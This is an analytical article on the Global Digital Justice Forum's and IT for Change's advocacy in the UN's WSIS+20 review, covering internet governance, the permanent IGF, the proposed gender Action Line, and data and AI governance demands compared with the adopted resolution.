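# IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum in the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society

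## The summit, its review and the coalition

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on digital technology and development that met twice, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments there aimed to build a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society. The UN General Assembly reviewed the results in 2015 and again after twenty years. The second review, WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025 with the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution A/RES/80/173.

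The Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum) is a coalition of civil society organisations, led mainly from the Global South. IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in India, acts as its secretariat. The Forum wanted the review to curb the power of large technology companies and to give developing countries more say over the internet, data and artificial intelligence. Like other non-governmental bodies, it could submit text and speak at consultations, but it could not take part in the negotiations.

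### What Geneva and Tunis left open

In Geneva, governments agreed on a declaration of principles and a plan of action, but not on who should pay to close the gap in access between rich and poor countries or who should govern the internet. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, an account of the review sympathetic to shared governance, two groups took up these questions before Tunis. The group on finance led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which closed in 2009. The other proposed a standing forum for discussion but did not settle what role governments should play.

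The Tunis Agenda, the main text of the 2005 session, responded to that gap with the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and a process called "enhanced cooperation". The IGF is a UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss policy but take no binding decisions. Enhanced cooperation was meant to let governments deal with public policy for the internet on an equal footing with each other. Only the IGF became an institution. It first met in Athens in 2006 and now has more than 170 national and regional offshoots. Enhanced cooperation led to two working groups and two reports that CircleID calls controversial. The Global Digital Justice Forum and a number of governments still consider it an unfulfilled part of the Tunis agreement.

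Both working groups were part of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body that reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council and reviews progress on WSIS each year. The Geneva plan set eleven fields for the practical work, called Action Lines and numbered C1 to C11, and UN agencies look after each one. These fields include infrastructure (C2), capacity building (C4), media (C9) and ethics (C10).

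In September 2024, UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) together with the Pact for the Future. The Compact overlaps with WSIS and covers digital divides, the digital economy, safety and rights online, data governance and AI. In it, member states reaffirmed their commitment to the WSIS outcomes. Anyone who wanted to change the UN's approach to technology therefore had two texts to try to influence, one after the other, and the Forum began with the Compact.

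### How the coalition grew

IT for Change, the coalition's secretariat, records the coalition's work on a web page titled *Global Digital Justice Forum*. The first input listed there dates from 3 February 2023, at a preliminary consultation on the Compact. Seven more followed by June, at sessions on subjects from connectivity to AI. Every speaker the record names for 2023 and 2024 came from IT for Change. An organisation's own website will favour its own staff, but the list suggests that the secretariat did much of the routine work.

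The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, a long text from April 2023, named 15 members, including Oxfam International, the union federation Public Services International, the feminist network DAWN and Third World Network. Six other groups, mostly Latin American, "validated" the text without being members. The Forum already had a name and a list of members in 2023, so the South African Press Council's *Experts gather to work on civil society digital justice strategy* (2025) must be wrong to date its founding to early 2024.

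The pace changed in early 2024. From 3 to 5 March, the Forum, IT for Change, Third World Network and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) held a strategy meeting in Penang, Malaysia, titled *From WSIS to Now* (2024). In a statement to that year's WSIS event in Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) described itself as a coalition of "30 plus organizations".

APC, an international network of groups working on internet access and rights, was not among the 15 names listed in 2023, but it became the secretariat's main partner. It co-organised the Penang meeting and worked with IT for Change on *WSIS+20* (2024), a special edition of APC's report series GISWatch. The two organisations convened the next strategy meeting, in Johannesburg on 10 and 11 February 2025, where Forum members and African partners prepared for the review and for that summer's UN conference on development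 finance in Seville. APC also published the coalition's statements in several languages, and by 2025 it counted itself a member.

The fullest list of the Forum's members is in a joint statement that the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS and the Global Digital Justice Forum published in autumn 2025 on the first full draft of the outcome document. The list names 44 organisations and 16 individuals. It includes all 15 organisations from 2023 but none of the six that only validated the earlier text. Sixteen organisations endorsed the statement from outside, though three of them also appear in the list of members, apparently by mistake.

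Six organisations, including APC, belonged to both coalitions behind that statement, even though the two differed on internet governance. The Global Digital Rights Coalition works to advance multistakeholder governance (governance shared among governments, companies, civil society and technical experts), while the Forum's 2023 submission had rejected the version that gives all of them equal standing. The two coalitions could still agree on human rights.

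CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) gives the latest figure for the coalition's size, 45 organisations in July 2026. By then the coalition had turned to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It made a written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on 7 May and issued a joint statement (2026) with the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations, on 3 July. At the end of July, it and four other coalitions published a *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on the first Dialogue.

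### The communiqué and the call to action

Two texts from the first half of 2025 set out what the coalition stood for. The shorter is the Global Digital Justice Forum's *The Johannesburg Communiqué for a Just Digital Future* (2025), from February. The members attack the "Broligarchy", a few Silicon Valley firms aligned with the US government, and reject a digital order run by "corporate greed and state control". They call for a "global digital constitutionalism", laws against the monopolistic and extractive powers of corporations, and global civic action. It is a rallying text and does not mention WSIS. APC's website has an early count of over 50 endorsing organisations, collectives and individuals, while IT for Change's page on the communiqué lists over 150, including 34 members of the Forum. Neither page is dated.

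The Forum's call to action, "Digital Justice, Now!", was meant for the review. The French edition, *La justice numérique, maintenant !* (2025), is dated April 2025, while APC gives May as the month of issue. The call has four agendas, which IT for Change's *GDJF's Call to Action for WSIS+20 and Beyond* lists in English.

The first agenda is "human rights adequate to the digital paradigm". The Forum argues that existing rights need new rights to support them if they are to mean anything online. In its view, equality requires transparent algorithms, for example, and a right to knowledge requires that communities can innovate with data they hold in common. The second agenda treats the internet as "a global communications commons". The Forum asks for affordable access for everyone and for open, decentralised networks in place of the large social media companies' closed platforms.

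The third agenda, on economics, is titled "digital non-alignment", which the Forum defines as the freedom of every country to make its own technological choices without formally siding with or against a major digital power. It includes the coalition's demands on trade, tax, intellectual property and public funding. The fourth agenda, on sustainability, draws on environmental law. It would apply the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration to national plans for data and AI, and would give the public a right to information and participation in decisions about digital innovation, modelled on the Aarhus Convention.

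The Forum attached a request for each Action Line to these agendas. Most repeat its May 2024 statement nearly word for word. The 2025 additions include interoperable platforms under C2, guidance on corporate due diligence under C10, and a new Action Line on gender equality. In its written comments on the review's elements paper, *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025), the Forum said the new line should contain targets and indicators, mandatory gender impact assessments, gender budgeting and measures against online violence. Governments did not adopt this twelfth line. In paragraph 18 of the resolution, they reaffirmed the original eleven Action Lines, "as defined in the Geneva Plan of Action".

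Support for the call is hard to measure. Shortly before the IGF in June 2025, APC reported support from over 70 organisations, but another page on its website gives the same figure for organisations and individuals combined. In ITU's *Centering People and Planet in the WSIS+20 and beyond* (2025), the organisers of a session on 8 July claimed the support of more than 100 organisations and individuals. The endorsers in these counts are not necessarily members of the coalition. For example, Colnodo, a Colombian group that APC quoted when the campaign began, appears in the autumn list only as an outside endorser.

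### How the review worked

The General Assembly set the rules for the review on 27 March 2025. Ambassadors Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya ran the review as co-facilitators, producing the drafts and looking for wording that every government could accept.

The early stages were open. In June the co-facilitators published an elements paper, which outlined the topics, and took comments on it at the IGF in Norway, at the WSIS Forum in Geneva (a separate annual UN event) and in two rounds of consultation. Nandini Chami spoke for IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum (2025) at a consultation on 9 June. At the July session in Geneva, the campaign presented its demands to officials from Brazil, Switzerland, South Africa and Australia. The Zero Draft, the first full text, came out at the end of August and drew more than 100 written comments. The Global Digital Justice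 Forum (2025) submitted its comments, a document of about 45 pages, on 3 October.

The co-facilitators drew on such comments when writing Rev 1 of the outcome document (2025), issued on 7 November, and Rev 2 (2025), issued on 3 December. On 8 December the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change (2025) asked for specific changes to Rev 2, above all a return to the Zero Draft's wording on internet governance. This was nearly the last chance for a written comment to have any effect. Governments began the final negotiations at UN headquarters the next day and kept everyone else out. They did not let even the review's own multistakeholder sounding board attend as a silent observer.

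CircleID reports that few governments had come to the earlier consultations either. When a later draft matches a request from the Forum, that alone is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, because many others had commented and developing countries often wanted the same thing.

The closed phase nearly ended in failure. By 11 December delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed text, around most of the 127 paragraphs. That evening the co-facilitators circulated Rev 3 (2025) under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a government objects by a deadline. On 12 December several governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said that it could not support the document. Rev 4 (2025), dated 13 December, also met opposition. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then intervened and worked out a final version overnight, which delegations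 received on the morning of 16 December. Afnic, the French domain name registry, gives the same sequence of events.

That week, after Rev 3, when the United States seemed likely to call a vote, leading US technology organisations wrote to urge the State Department to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The United States did not call a vote, though it is not known whether the letter was the deciding factor. The Forum had no comparable access to a government that could block the text.

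IT for Change addressed the Assembly on 17 December, shortly before the decision, when the text was already settled. Its speaker, who had three minutes, described an Indian worker folding towels with a camera strapped to the head to produce training data for AI, and asked for levies on technology companies and an "international AI constitution".

### What governments objected to

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning that no government asked for a vote. Many governments still put their objections on record. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a machine-made transcript with some errors, contains their statements.

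The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted above all that the text does not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, used in climate agreements, all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. India called the omission "a dangerous precedent". The group also wanted firmer language on finance, sanctions and disinformation, and a stronger dialogue among governments within the IGF. It had asked for special reports on digital divides and on the effects of automation and AI on employment, but got neither.

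| Government | Objected to | Paragraphs named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | References to the Global Digital Compact and the UN's scientific panel on AI; an AI fellowship programme; language on disinformation, hate speech, climate, gender and the right to development; criticism of sanctions | 5 (own reading of "foreign occupation") |
| Saudi Arabia | Gender-based violence and reproductive health; the undefined term "community networks" | 11, 38, 79; 27, 64 |
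| Iran | The whole human rights section; gender terms | 11, 38, 76, 79 |
| Russia | "Information integrity"; a digital role for the UN human rights office | 77, 78, 119 |
| Argentina | The 2030 Agenda, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact; gender; disinformation and hate speech | None |
| Israel | The reference to territories under foreign occupation | 5 |
| Ukraine | Criticism of sanctions | 52 |
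| Nigeria | Will read the terms on sexual violence and reproductive health according to national law | None |

The Forum's call to action combines economic demands with demands on human rights and gender. This put the Forum in an awkward position, because the governments that spoke that afternoon mostly wanted one set without the other. Iran was the clearest case. Its delegate complained that the text makes the IGF a substitute for enhanced cooperation and asked for clear duties for large technology companies, both positions the Forum could have supported, but then dissociated Iran from everything on human rights. The United States, which had already voted against the CSTD's resolution on the review in April, rejected the language on both gender and the right to development.

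The US delegate stated that the text neither creates nor changes any obligation under international law, and the Iranian delegate similarly called it voluntary. The next full review is due in 2035, with a progress report through the CSTD every two years until then.

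## Who should govern the internet

The Global Digital Justice Forum wants governments to be on an equal footing with each other, but it does not want companies to be on an equal footing with governments. The dispute is hard to follow because the Tunis Agenda uses "equal footing" to refer to governments, while supporters of multistakeholder governance often apply it to all participants. In its 2023 submission on the Global Digital Compact, the Forum called the equal standing of companies a "failed model" that had given large technology firms "an illegitimate seat at the policy table".

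### The argument and its basis in the Tunis Agenda

The reasoning begins with a conflict of interest. A company that helps write rules as an equal can weaken or delay even those meant to bind it. The Forum gave two examples in 2023. It said that the Metaverse Standards Forum, an industry-led group, strengthened the big platforms' closed systems, and that the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies against violent extremist content, was ineffective against online hate.

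The Forum concludes that governments should make public policy for the internet, but must consult everyone else before they decide. It adds that all governments must have an equal say. Otherwise, power over the internet could pass from a few companies to a few countries, and the Forum opposes control by either.

These steps rest on five paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda, published as WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005):

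- Paragraph 29: management of the internet across borders should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and governments, business, civil society and international organisations should all take a full part in it.
- Paragraph 34: governments, the private sector and civil society develop the internet's rules "in their respective roles".
- Paragraph 35: authority over public policy for the internet is "the sovereign right of States". Business has an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society "especially at community level".
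- Paragraph 68: all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" and should develop public policy in consultation with all stakeholders.
- Paragraph 69: enhanced cooperation should let governments carry out this role on an equal footing, but not in day-to-day technical and operational matters.

This is a solid basis for dividing roles, but other paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda support involving other groups in governance. In paragraph 37, governments called for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". In paragraph 55, they recognised that the existing arrangements, with business leading day-to-day operations, had worked. Under paragraph 71, even enhanced cooperation was to involve all stakeholders in their respective roles. The Forum can fairly claim that Tunis did not give companies the same authority as governments, but governments were still meant to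 work with other stakeholders.

Paragraph 35 also disadvantages the Forum itself, a coalition that wants to influence global rules, because the paragraph places civil society mainly at community level.

The evidence on corporate influence is weaker than the case based on the texts. In October 2025 the Forum cited that summer's UN conference on development finance in Seville, where it said the private sector made up 40 per cent of attendance and noted a push for private investment. Civil society groups complained of restricted access, and some alleged that campaign materials had been confiscated. But Seville was a conference of governments, so if companies had too much influence there, leaving the decisions to governments will not by itself limit corporate influence.

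### From a new mechanism to an agenda item

The Global Digital Justice Forum makes its most precise demands in *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), its paragraph-by-paragraph comments of 3 October on the United Nations' *Zero Draft*. Comparing the two documents shows what the coalition wanted to add.

In paragraph 108, the co-facilitators wrote that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The Forum added that enhanced cooperation is distinct from the IGF, though the two complement and reinforce each other. The International Telecommunication Union had also noted, in a background paper for its *World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum* (2013), that the IGF and enhanced cooperation "have generally been recognized as two distinct processes".

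Paragraph 109 of the Zero Draft only recalled the work of the CSTD's working group on enhanced cooperation. Here the Forum asked for something practical: a standing item on the agenda of the CSTD's annual session, where governments would discuss public policy for the internet. It argued that the list of such issues keeps growing, most recently with big data and generative AI. (A separate request would have had the CSTD follow up the Global Digital Compact's work on data and AI.)

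This was a much smaller demand than the Forum made in 2023, when it wanted a separate mechanism for enhanced cooperation. It also wanted governments to expand the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, with binding standards on matters such as interoperability, security and personal data. An agenda item would have given governments a regular place to talk but no new power to make decisions. It would also have cost little, since the CSTD already meets every year to review WSIS.

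To address the problem of fixed roles, the Forum proposed adding to paragraph 120 that each stakeholder's role should depend on the issue, so that the outcome is legitimate and serves the public interest. Civil society could then have a larger role on some issues than paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda suggests, and companies a smaller one. The Forum cited the statement of NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in Brazil, which calls for a "flexible" interpretation of roles according to the issue. The Forum inserted "only" in brackets into its quotation, which makes the sentence sound stricter. Flexibility could just as well justify giving companies equal standing on some issues.

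The Forum also proposed a smaller edit to the definition of internet governance in paragraph 103. It wanted the definition to refer to "respective roles and responsibilities", and justified this as adopting the Tunis framework. But the Tunis definition has only "respective roles", and the longer phrase comes from other paragraphs.

The Forum wanted paragraph 121 to quote the Tunis sentences on the equal role of all governments. The Zero Draft already reaffirmed the sovereign equality of states, but in general terms.

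#### The IGF and ICANN

In its comments on the elements paper in the summer of 2025, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for the IGF's mandate to be "renewed", with dedicated funding to bring in people from developing countries and underrepresented communities. It did not ask for the IGF to be made permanent. The Zero Draft then made the IGF permanent in paragraph 115, and the Forum proposed no change to that paragraph in October.

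The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to be a "safe space" where social movements could challenge powerful companies and states, with sessions selected to leave room for minority views. The coalition objected to giving companies equal standing, but it did not reject the IGF. A company that speaks there as an equal gains influence, but no formal power over rules.

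ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates internet names and addresses, and its policies directly affect the domain name business. The US government supervised its central functions, known as IANA, until it transferred that role in 2016. The Forum argued in 2023 that the transfer was flawed because ICANN remained under US jurisdiction. It wanted ICANN to have legal immunity and to become an international entity "akin to the Red Cross".

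The Forum's comments on internet governance in the summer and October of 2025 omit that demand, as do its last-minute requests in December. The Forum gave no reason. The format left room for the demand, since the Forum proposed entire new paragraphs on other subjects. It may have judged that the demand had no chance, or it may have left the matter to enhanced cooperation, which under paragraph 70 of the Tunis Agenda includes principles for managing critical internet resources. Either way, the Forum had stopped pressing its case against the body where it makes the clearest practical difference who decides.

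### Paragraph 104 from draft to draft

In the summer, the Forum asked the co-facilitators to replace paragraph 59 of the elements paper with the original paragraph 29 of the Tunis Agenda. Paragraph 104 of the Zero Draft came close to the wording the Forum had requested. It described internet management as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes" and referred to the division of roles in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda. It also rejected "models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures".

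In October the Forum added one sentence from the rest of Tunis paragraph 29, on the fair distribution of resources, access for all, stability, security and multilingualism. By Rev 2, dated 3 December, the United Nations (2025) text had neither this sentence nor the original paragraph. Its new paragraph 89 described internet governance as "global and multistakeholder in nature".

| Text | Description of governance or management | Refers to "respective roles and responsibilities" | Rejects state-controlled architectures |
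|---|---|---|---|
| Tunis Agenda, para 29 | "multilateral, transparent and democratic" | No (para 31 does) | No |
| Zero Draft, para 104 | "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder" | Yes | Yes |
| Rev 2, para 89 | "global and multistakeholder" | Yes | No |
| Resolution, para 91 | "global and multi-stakeholder" | Yes | No |

On 8 December the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change asked for paragraph 104 of the Zero Draft to replace paragraph 89. They no longer insisted on the sentence they had added in October, and they were willing to accept the return of a paragraph that listed "multi-stakeholder" next to "multilateral" and condemned state control. These concessions make it hard to portray the coalition as wanting governments to run the internet. It wanted to restore the word "multilateral" and the reference to states' authority over public policy.

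The request failed. In Rev 4, the United Nations (2025) text kept the sentence from Rev 2, moved it to paragraph 91 and joined it to the sentence on the Geneva and Tunis outcomes and enhanced cooperation. Governments adopted it in that form. The practical loss is limited, since they also reaffirmed the Tunis Agenda as a whole, including paragraphs 29 and 35. But a government that wants to quote language on the sovereign right of states over internet policy now has to quote the 2005 Tunis Agenda.

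### The case for shared governance

The technical community had put the opposing case a year earlier, while governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. On 1 July 2024, Appelquist, Baron and colleagues addressed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) to the Secretary-General and his technology envoy. The signatories, all acting in a personal capacity, included World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and Brian Carpenter, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, a senior internet standards committee.

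The signatories based their argument mainly on how the internet works. It consists of separate networks whose operators take part for their own reasons, so it has no centre of control. Voluntary, consensus-based bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force developed its standards. The signatories feared that if governments imposed a hierarchy on technical matters, they would erode the design that made the internet useful. Some proposals for the Compact could be read as requiring such centralised governance. The signatories also complained that states were negotiating the Compact and giving others only weak ways to take part.

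They did accept that governments have to deal with abuse, and that technical design cannot by itself solve misinformation or inequality.

In its reply, the Global Digital Justice Forum acknowledged the engineers' "enormous work" and considered their participation vital, but disagreed with them about the status quo they were defending. Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today*, which sides with the Forum, summarizes the reply as a warning that existing governance has entrenched "Big Tech fiefdoms".

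The two positions overlap more than this exchange suggests. The engineers wanted to protect technical work, which paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda already excludes from enhanced cooperation, and the Forum was mostly concerned with market power and public policy. They clash where a technical standard is also a policy choice. The Forum's 2023 plan to set binding interoperability and security standards by treaty would have alarmed the signatories, but an agenda item at the CSTD would not.

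The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, objected to enhanced cooperation itself. In its comments on the WSIS+20 elements paper, it described the term as "diplomatic cover" for a dispute over who should supervise the root of the domain name system. The group considers the term obsolete because the United States gave up that role in 2016. It also regards digital sovereignty as a threat to the internet's unity and to economic development.

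This may be a good account of why governments fought so hard over the issue in 2005, but it does not fit the wording they agreed on, which covers "international public policy issues pertaining to the Internet" in general. In paragraph 58 they stated that internet governance includes more than names and addresses. The Forum's point about new issues is therefore a fair answer to the claim that the mandate has expired. However, the Forum offered little evidence that the CSTD would handle those issues better than existing bodies.

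Six of the Forum's organisations also belonged to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, whose position was closer to that of the engineers. These six evidently saw the choice as less stark than the Forum's 2023 language implied. They also had a practical reason to be wary of processes run by governments alone, because both coalitions were shut out of the final WSIS+20 negotiations.

### A permanent IGF with partial funding

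In paragraph 99 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. Its secretariat stays with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), with "appropriate staffing and resources". The Internet Governance Project had asked for permanence, but governments did not agree to its other request, that the General Assembly hand oversight of the mandate to the IGF itself.

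They went no further than the Zero Draft on enhanced cooperation. They repeated that the Tunis provisions apply and recalled the old working group, but did not call the process distinct from the IGF or create the CSTD agenda item. They moved the sovereign equality of states up to paragraph 4 but left out the Tunis sentences the Forum wanted to quote. In paragraph 105, they added "within their respective roles and responsibilities" to the praise of multistakeholder participation. That phrase was close to the Forum's position, but they did not adopt its proposal to define roles issue by issue.

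The most important change for governments is in paragraph 101, where the Assembly called on the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". The Rev 4 draft had still called this a "segment" of the IGF. The dialogue gives governments some of what enhanced cooperation promised, but inside the IGF, while the Global Digital Justice Forum had asked for a process outside it. A government that opposes a separate process can now say that governments already have a place to talk.

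In April 2026, experts from governments, business, civil society and the technical community met in New York to discuss how to carry this out. UN DESA's summary, *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), contains non-binding suggestions on which participants broadly agreed. They wanted to keep the "Government Dialogue" within the multistakeholder model and avoid parallel processes. They suggested that it could adapt existing formats, such as the ministerial sessions that host countries organise before the main meeting, and cited a 2025 session in Norway between governments and private companies as a good example. This is quite different from the Global Digital Justice Forum's idea of governments discussing public policy among themselves.

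The Forum's wish for more dissenting voices received a little more attention. The experts suggested recording who speaks at the IGF and how often, to bring in new people. They also proposed more members from the Global South on the Leadership Panel, a group of prominent figures that promotes the IGF.

Funding is the weak point of the permanent mandate. In Rev 2, governments considered a funding proposal based on "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions". The final text only invites the Secretary-General to propose a way to ensure sustainable funding, and to do so during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. The UN was short of money. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the regular budget approved about two weeks after the resolution was $270 million lower than in 2025 and largely followed a proposal to cut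 almost 19 per cent of posts.

The experts in New York therefore expected only partial support from the regular budget. Other sources would still cover most of the cost of staff, premises and activities, and the experts suggested asking telecommunications operators and technology companies for more money. They also wanted to preserve support for participants from developing countries, as the Forum had asked. But the Forum's "safe space" for challenging powerful companies may depend in part on those companies' donations. The funding model is closer to the one favored by the Internet Governance Project, which wanted half of the IGF's money to come from outside the UN within three years.

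The Internet Governance Forum is due to hold its first annual meeting under its permanent mandate in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF*.

### The missing gender Action Line

The Forum's request for a dedicated Action Line on gender was also about who is responsible for what. The Zero Draft asked everyone in charge of an Action Line to treat gender equality as a core theme and to involve UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality. The Forum wanted to keep this and add the dedicated line. It argued that getting more women online is not enough when platform design amplifies misogyny and the companies profit from it.

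A theme shared by eleven lines can easily become nobody's main task. A separate line for gender would have had an agency in charge and a place in the regular reviews. But it could also have given the other agencies an excuse to leave gender to someone else, which is presumably why the Forum wanted both a separate line and gender included in the other eleven.

Governments kept only the shared theme, in paragraph 112. They also removed some ways to measure progress. The Zero Draft committed to gender-disaggregated targets and indicators for connectivity, but by Rev 4 the corresponding paragraph no longer mentioned gender.

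Under paragraph 113, the agencies must draw up a road map for each Action Line, with possible targets and indicators, and report to the CSTD in 2027. They could still include the gender targets the Forum asked for, but the paragraph does not require them to.

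## Data and AI governance

The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted every country to be free to make its own rules on data and AI, but it also wanted all countries to accept limits on harmful technology. These aims can conflict, because a government free to make its own rules may choose weak ones. The Forum made most of its proposals in its October 2025 comments on the Zero Draft.

### Shared formats and shared rules for data

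In paragraph 94 of the United Nations Zero Draft, the co-facilitators called "responsible and interoperable data governance" essential for development. The Forum wanted the wording changed to "responsible, equitable and contextually interoperable" because interoperability can mean two different things.

Technical interoperability means systems use common data formats and protocols. The Forum supports it as a way to weaken monopolies, because users can then move their data from one service to another. Interoperable data governance means countries' legal regimes are compatible, including their data-handling rules, consumer rights, oversight bodies and enforcement. The Forum fears that countries will achieve this by settling on the lowest common standard. They might agree on a few rights, such as privacy, and ignore who benefits economically from the data. The Forum cites a survey by UNCTAD,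 the UN's trade and development body, which found that countries differ in how they define sensitive data and understand consent and the public interest.

Interoperable laws could lead to a race to the bottom, but countries can also make their laws compatible by raising the weaker standards. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, interoperable frameworks could help align national rules with human rights standards and protect privacy more consistently across borders. The Forum did not reject interoperable laws altogether, but it did not explain how far the word "contextually" would let a country depart from common rules. It said only that the rules should serve public value and distributive justice.

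The Forum proposed a new paragraph 94a that would make "mutuality, solidarity and the sovereign equality of all states" the basic norms for international data governance. Sovereign equality comes from the Geneva Declaration of 2003. Solidarity comes from academic work on "data solidarity", which has three parts: making it easier to use data in ways that greatly benefit the public, preventing harm, and sharing corporate profits from data with the public. Profit sharing would change the most, but the Forum mentioned it only in its explanation. The proposed paragraph refers more vaguely to "mutual benefit" and "the greater good of society".

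Governments accepted neither change. In paragraph 81 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly kept the Zero Draft's sentence on interoperable data governance. It also weakened the next paragraph, which "notes" the approaches to data in the Global Digital Compact, whereas the Zero Draft had "reaffirmed" them. The resolution's section on data governance uses the word "equitable" only in paragraph 83, on the CSTD's working group.

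### The CSTD working group

Governments had requested this group in the Compact. It has 27 member states and 27 other members: eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from academia and four from the technical community. It works by consensus, so a company representative can in principle hold up a recommendation. The Forum objects to this kind of influence in internet governance, but Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change is a member of the group.

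At the group's first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that data governance is a national matter, consistent with state sovereignty. It wanted the group to share information and build capacity rather than write universal principles, and it opposed a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals. The United States used sovereignty to argue against any common rules, while the Forum invokes it to protect weaker countries from rules written by others.

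In July 2025 the group's members agreed on terms of reference that cite paragraph 48 of the Compact without repeating its wording. They divided the work into four tracks covering principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and cross-border data flows. In October the Forum asked governments to list these topics in paragraph 96 of the Zero Draft. The governments did not, but this made little difference because the group was already working on all four.

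According to Digital Watch, the interoperability track's synthesis of 31 contributions included warnings about lower data protection standards and greater market concentration. The Forum shares these concerns. IT for Change had written a submission for the track, so the warnings may have come partly from it.

In January 2026, Gurumurthy urged the group to take a "cross-track approach" (*Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*). The recommendation drew on an analysis by IT for Change, whose staff read the submissions to all four tracks and found the questions "deeply interlinked" (*Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, 2026). The approach matters for the Forum's demands because the group could otherwise agree on data flows and leave the sharing of benefits for later.

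The group has taken longer than planned. It originally scheduled its sixth and last meeting for April 2026, but UNCTAD (2026) lists that meeting for 18 and 19 June. Members were still preparing their report for the seventh meeting, on 8 and 9 September, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026), and a United Nations (2026) timetable lists an eighth for 4 and 5 November. The deadline is the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs for a year from September 2026. If members cannot agree on an issue, the chair will describe both sides in a note, without calling either the majority.

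### Limits on AI

In paragraph 15 of the Zero Draft, the co-facilitators recognised that new technologies bring risks and need human oversight. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to add the precautionary principle and impact assessments on fundamental rights for "all technological systems".

It described the precautionary principle in two ways. In the stricter version, states must give up an application if there are reasonable signs that it could seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is inconclusive. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration only bars states from using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, so it may require only safeguards for a technology that the stricter version could stop. The Forum acknowledged that there is no uniform understanding of the principle, but did not specify in its paragraph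 which version it wanted. Assessing every system would also be hardest for the developing countries the Forum wants to help, because they often have few regulators.

The demand in paragraph 97 was narrower, that states and others should not use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The Forum said the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, calls for a moratorium on such systems. Governments may already have agreed not to use them. Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, IT for Change's assessment of the review, cites a joint civil society submission that identified this commitment in two earlier General Assembly resolutions, 78/213 and 78/265. In paragraph 70 of the WSIS+20 resolution, governments recalled resolution 78/213 but did not repeat the commitment.

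The Forum proposed a new paragraph 98a that would have called for impact assessments, mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents, and remedies for people harmed. It modeled the reporting duty on the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents such as deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. The Forum wanted a similar duty worldwide but did not say who would receive the reports.

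In paragraph 99, it proposed that UNESCO write guidelines on what developers should disclose about a model, including its training data, its architecture, the computing power it uses and whether its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are available. Outsiders could then audit the model. UNESCO can publish such guidelines but cannot force companies to follow them.

In paragraph 100, the Forum asked for international cooperation on "a shared cloud and data infrastructure" modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. It cited UNCTAD's proposal for a similar arrangement for AI. Researchers around the world would share computing power that few countries can afford alone.

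The Forum's ideas on copyright were the least developed. It argued that fair use, which permits some uses of protected works without permission, does not stop companies from exploiting the public domain and the "cultural commons" to train generative AI. It suggested "new principles such as fair learning" but did not define the term or include it in any paragraph it proposed. In paragraph 97 it asked only for a "balanced approach" to intellectual property that enriches the public domain. It also supported payment for creators and protection against unauthorised use by AI companies. These measures would help authors who hold copyright, but the Forum did not propose the different rule needed to protect traditional knowledge and art forms, which often have no copyright owner to pay.

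| Forum's demand, October 2025 | Closest wording in the adopted resolution |
|---|---|
| Precaution and rights impact assessments (para 15) | Identify and reduce risks, ensure human oversight (para 13) |
| No AI that cannot comply with human rights law (para 97) | Uphold human rights law throughout a technology's life cycle (para 70) |
| Impact assessments, incident reporting and remedies (para 98a) | Human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies, but no incident reporting (para 70) |
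| Disclosure guidelines from UNESCO (para 99) | None in the AI paragraphs |
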